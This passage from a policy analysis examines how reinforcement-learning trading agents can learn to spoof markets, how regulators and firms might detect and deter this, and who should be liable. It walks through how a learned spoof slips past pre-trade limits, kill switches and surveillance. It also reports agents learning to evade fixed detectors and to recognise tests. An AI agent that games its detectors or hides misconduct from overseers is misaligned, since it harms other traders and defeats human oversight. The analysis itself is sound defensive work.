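Britain inherited a version of the European rules and also holds senior managers personally responsible. A regulator can sanction a manager who did not take reasonable steps to stop the firm breaking a rule in the area they run. Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would have to answer for AI that went wrong. What counts as reasonable is less clear. *New winds blowing*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, hinted in an October 2024 speech at guidance for managers who use AI. In a survey she cited, only a third of firms said they completely understood the AI they had installed.

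### How a learned spoof gets through

In an invented trade, a spoofer buys 1,000 shares at $100.01, places three false bids of 1,000 shares each, sells at $100.10 and cancels the bids.

| Step | Pre-trade limits | Kill switch | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the shares | Let it through | No use | Nothing suspicious yet |
| Place the false bids | Stop them only if they are too large | Withdraws them, if somebody has noticed | Large bids, possibly honest |
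| Move the bids up | Stop it only if the messages are too frequent | Same | A pattern begins to form |
| Sell the shares | Let it through | Too late for the buyer | A sale while large bids are open |
| Cancel the bids | Let it through | Does the same thing | The whole pattern is visible |

Price limits don't stop spoofing, because a false bid has to sit close to the market price to mislead anyone. The kill switch can prevent the next round of spoofing, but it doesn't help at the end of the current one, because it cancels every unfilled order, which the spoofer was about to do anyway.

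Limits on bid size do more to reduce the profit from spoofing. In Byrd's market, the unconstrained agent made $120,997 a day with bids of 1,500 shares and $23,644 with bids of 750. A cap of 750 shares would have cut its profit by about 80%, but it would still have earned 58 times as much as the agent that couldn't spoof. An agent that could split a large bid into several small ones might lose less, unless the cap applied to their total. The cap would also hinder honest traders with large orders.

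Surveillance can detect the pattern, but only after the buyer has overpaid. RTS 6 allows up to five seconds for a real-time alert about disorderly trading, and Coscia's programs could finish seven rounds in that time. An alert about manipulation may come as late as the next day, after the programs would have placed about 9,000 more large orders. A one-day delay is still much better than the two years that passed before Coscia had to pay anything.

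Of these duties, only the test before launch can stop a learned spoof before anybody loses money. RTS 6 leaves much of the test's design to the firm, and an easy test will miss the problem. A spoofing agent can pass a test that checks only whether it communicates correctly with the exchange. If the firm replays old prices, the tester will see the agent's bids and cancellations but not their effect on other traders. A simulated market in which other traders react could reveal that the agent's profit depends on bids that never trade.

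These rules suit software that changes only when somebody edits it. While Byrd's agent is learning, it updates an entry in its table after every step. If a firm left learning on in a live market, it would soon be running a different version from the one that passed the test, although nobody had made a substantial change. The simplest remedy is to switch learning off before the test and to test any later version before installing it.

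### Where regulators stand in late 2026

British regulators long said that general rules like these were enough for AI. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (1 April 2026), Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank of England was taking a "wait and see" approach. She defended rules that treat all technologies alike, but said the Bank was keeping them under review.

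Three months later, Breeden (2026) sounded less sure. In *Agents of change*, she said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was probably unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took this as a signal that the Bank saw a need for AI-specific rules, though the speech was more tentative, saying that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed".

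In the speech, Breeden also raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented it as a possibility for the Bank to explore in simulations with foreign partners, not as a plan. The switch would not stop an ordinary spoof, because a spoofer needs the market to keep working and moves the price by only a few cents.

In the same research, the Bank also wants to know whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, which in RL would mean changing the reward. Its main concern is herding, where many agents sell at once and turn a fall in prices into a crash. A reward that discourages herding would be hard to write for a single agent, because each sale may be harmless by itself and the agent can't easily tell how much of the fall it caused.

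In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of standing offers to buy and sell, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that a year earlier he had told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time. His later warning was about what could happen, so it doesn't contradict his earlier assessment of current risk.

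The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that agents have become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents show how hard they are to align and control, individually and in groups. Its summary treats this mainly as a cyber and operational risk, not as market abuse. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks the use of agents in systemically important functions is still limited, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

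Business Quarter also reports an October survey that shows how much authority British financial firms have given agents so far. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These categories describe how freely an agent can act, not how it was trained, so they don't show how many firms trade with a program that was rewarded for profit in training. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders think fully agentic trading is still distant, partly because an agent might go rogue.

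In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices market abuse, including spoofing. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in October that the pace of AI had magnified the risk of such abuse (Investment Week, *FCA chief*, 2026).

### What regulators can see

Regulators have started to use AI themselves. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that they use it to monitor firms' exposures and communications. According to Breeden's April letter, the Bank's supervisors were exploring language models that extract data and answer questions in plain English.

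Monitoring communications works well against people because they tend to discuss their schemes, as Coscia did with his programmer. An agent with a table of numbers sends no messages, so an investigator would have to detect its spoofing from its orders.

Regulators have an advantage over almost everyone else in detecting spoofing, because a regulator that can link every order to a trader can look for spoofing that the victims have no way to trace. Studies that Byrd reviews suggest that detection depends heavily on the data. A neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump and dump but not spoofing. Researchers with private data from a Brazilian broker, which identified each trader by a code, could pick out likely spoofers. Another group used data from Chinese regulators to identify the days on which spoofing had taken place.

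### Should regulators require detectors during training?

Byrd proposes that regulators "recommend or mandate" a set of misconduct detectors as a firm's "best faith effort" to prevent accidental disruption. This would make the regulator's rules part of training, as would Hall's proposed constitution for trading models.

The best argument for reward shaping is that it reduces harm. In Byrd's market, it cut the ten fast traders' losses by 89%, to about $786,000 a day. The guided agent may still have been manipulating the market in a way the detector missed, but even then its victims would have lost much less.

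Several detectors should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose a new kind of spoof has a 20% chance of getting past each of five detectors. It gets past all five about once in 3,100 attempts if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time if they all have the same blind spot. False alarms also add up. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of honest trading, five independent ones together flag nearly 5%.

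Byrd's tests show how easily a firm could assemble a set of detectors that all miss the same kind of spoofing. Six designs of neural network each missed no more than six of about 16,900 spoofing sequences. But all six had learned from the same hand-written spoofing program, so a firm could install the whole set, report excellent results and still have no protection against a spoof that works differently. A regulator would do better to require detectors trained on different schemes, including real cases from its own files. Byrd accepts that guidance can stop only the behaviour it detects, and calls for work on making detectors robust.

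Training would also push the agent to evade a fixed official detector, even if nobody at the firm wanted it to. Jiang and colleagues' coding model and Wang and Wellman's disguised spoofer both learned to get past one.

Keeping some detectors secret for a final examination would help only if firms can't keep submitting new agents. Suppose a firm's agents all learn to spoof, and the examination catches each one 90% of the time. If the firm submits 20 independently trained agents, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. An honest firm could also end up with a spoofing agent that passes, without realising it, by treating each failure as a fault to fix and retraining until the fault seems to disappear. The regulator should therefore count the failures as well as the pass, and reveal little about why an agent failed.

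The examination could also include tests that don't score patterns of orders. For example, the examiner could guarantee that every bid will trade, or force a rival to cut its price. An agent would find it harder to pass these tests by rearranging its orders, though it could still learn to recognise when it is being tested.

If every firm trains its agents against the same detectors, the agents may all find the same profitable gap and use it at the same time. This is a form of the herding that worries the Bank of England, so some variety in detectors is worth keeping, even if it leaves a few firms with worse ones.

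### Should such training count as a defence?

A firm that tests carefully and finds no problem already avoids liability under the American ban on spoofing, so a formal defence for such firms would matter more under the EU's rule on misleading signals and in claims by traders who lost money.

A complete defence would be a mistake. If an investigation showed that the guided agent in Byrd's market made its money by manipulation, the firm would still keep the profit and the victims would pay for the detector's error. Firms would also have little reason to improve a detector once it satisfied the regulator.

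Reducing only the punitive part of a settlement would avoid most of this. About $484 million of JPMorgan's $920 million settlement was compensation and surrendered profits, so in a similar case a firm with an excellent training record could have the whole penalty waived and still owe more than half of the total. The reduction should depend on how the finished agent performs in independent tests, not on its score from the detector used to train it.

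### Does the law reward firms for not looking?

A rule based on intent can give a firm a financial reason not to test its agent. Suppose a firm thinks there is an even chance that its agent has learned to spoof, which would bring in an extra $61,359 a day. If it tests the agent and finds spoofing, it must give up that money or knowingly break the law. The test therefore costs about $30,700 a day in expected profit. If the firm doesn't test, it keeps the profit and nobody there has the intent that the offence requires.

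Suppose the firm is liable whether or not it knew, and each day of spoofing carries a 10% chance of a $2 million sanction. The expected sanction is $200,000, so each day of spoofing loses the firm $138,641 overall. If there is an even chance that the agent spoofs, finding out whether it does is worth about $69,300 a day to the firm.

A duty to test changes the incentive in another way, because the firm can be in breach before any harm occurs:

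| Rule | Firm never tested | Firm tested well and found nothing | Firm found spoofing and went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Usually not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Liability without fault | Liable if the agent spoofs | Liable if the agent spoofs | Liable |
| Duty to test and act on the result | Liable | Not liable | Liable |

The European rules already include a duty to test, and British managers must take reasonable steps, so the American statute, taken alone, most clearly rewards ignorance. It is much easier to prove that a test report is missing than to prove wilful blindness.

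The duty has a weakness, because a firm can choose a test that its agent is sure to pass. This is a reason for the regulator to specify at least part of the test, and the best argument for some version of Byrd's mandate. Liability without fault would give firms a reason to do more than pass the test, since they would still have to pay for any harm their agents caused.

Neither rule makes a firm eager to test an agent that has already been trading for a year. A bad result would show that the agent must stop, and would also be evidence about everything it had done so far. Regulators can offset this by reducing penalties for firms that report what they find. It is better to require the test before launch, when the agent has made no trades that a bad result could call into question.

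### What training and supervision need from each other

Training can change the agent's behaviour before its first real order, while supervision usually begins after somebody has lost money. But supervision can work with a much less accurate detector. If surveillance has a 10% chance of catching the spoofing agent on any given day, and the firm switches the agent off once it is caught, the agent will last ten days on average and gain about $614,000. If the same detector were used to penalise spoofing during training, it would miss nine days of spoofing in ten, and the agent could keep profiting from those days for as long as it ran.

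That calculation works only if each day of surveillance brings a new chance of detection. An agent trained against the same detector may have learned a pattern that the detector always misses, and then a tenth day of surveillance is no more likely to succeed than the first. Supervisors therefore need at least some detectors that no firm has used in training.

Brokers and exchanges can also stop an agent without understanding what it has learned. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes financial infrastructure as a set of "reversible chokepoints" for controlling AI. A broker that carries an agent's orders is one of these, because it can disconnect an agent it suspects of misconduct and reconnect it if the suspicion proves wrong.

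New kinds of misconduct are easier for supervisors to notice because they can start from the losses rather than the pattern of orders. In Byrd's market, the guided agent's low score gave no sign of trouble, but a group of traders losing $786,000 a day would eventually complain. An investigator could then find out who had profited and why. This works less well when thousands of people each lose a little, and large losses can have legitimate causes. Once a regulator has confirmed a case, it can give firms the orders involved as new training examples. No simulator could have supplied these for a scheme nobody had thought of.

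Order records show a court what the agent did, and RTS 6 requires high-frequency trading firms to keep theirs for five years. That may be too short for a case like JPMorgan's, where the first false orders came more than twelve years before the settlement. Investigators can, however, tell a firm to keep records once they open a case. To test what the bids were for, an expert also needs a copy of the agent as it was when it made them, along with its reward and the simulator it was trained in. A firm that saves only the latest version of its agent destroys the best evidence about earlier versions, including evidence that might have cleared the firm.

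Better training will also make alerts harder to interpret. For example, a surveillance system might catch 90% of spoofers and wrongly flag 1% of honest agents. If 100 of 1,000 trading agents are spoofers, the system raises about 99 alerts, of which 90 are correct. If training reduces the number of spoofers to one, it raises about 11 alerts, of which at most one is correct. Investigators then have far fewer cases to examine, but a flagged agent is no longer probably guilty. They would have to rerun each flagged agent with its bids certain to trade, which they can do only if the firm has kept a copy of the agent.
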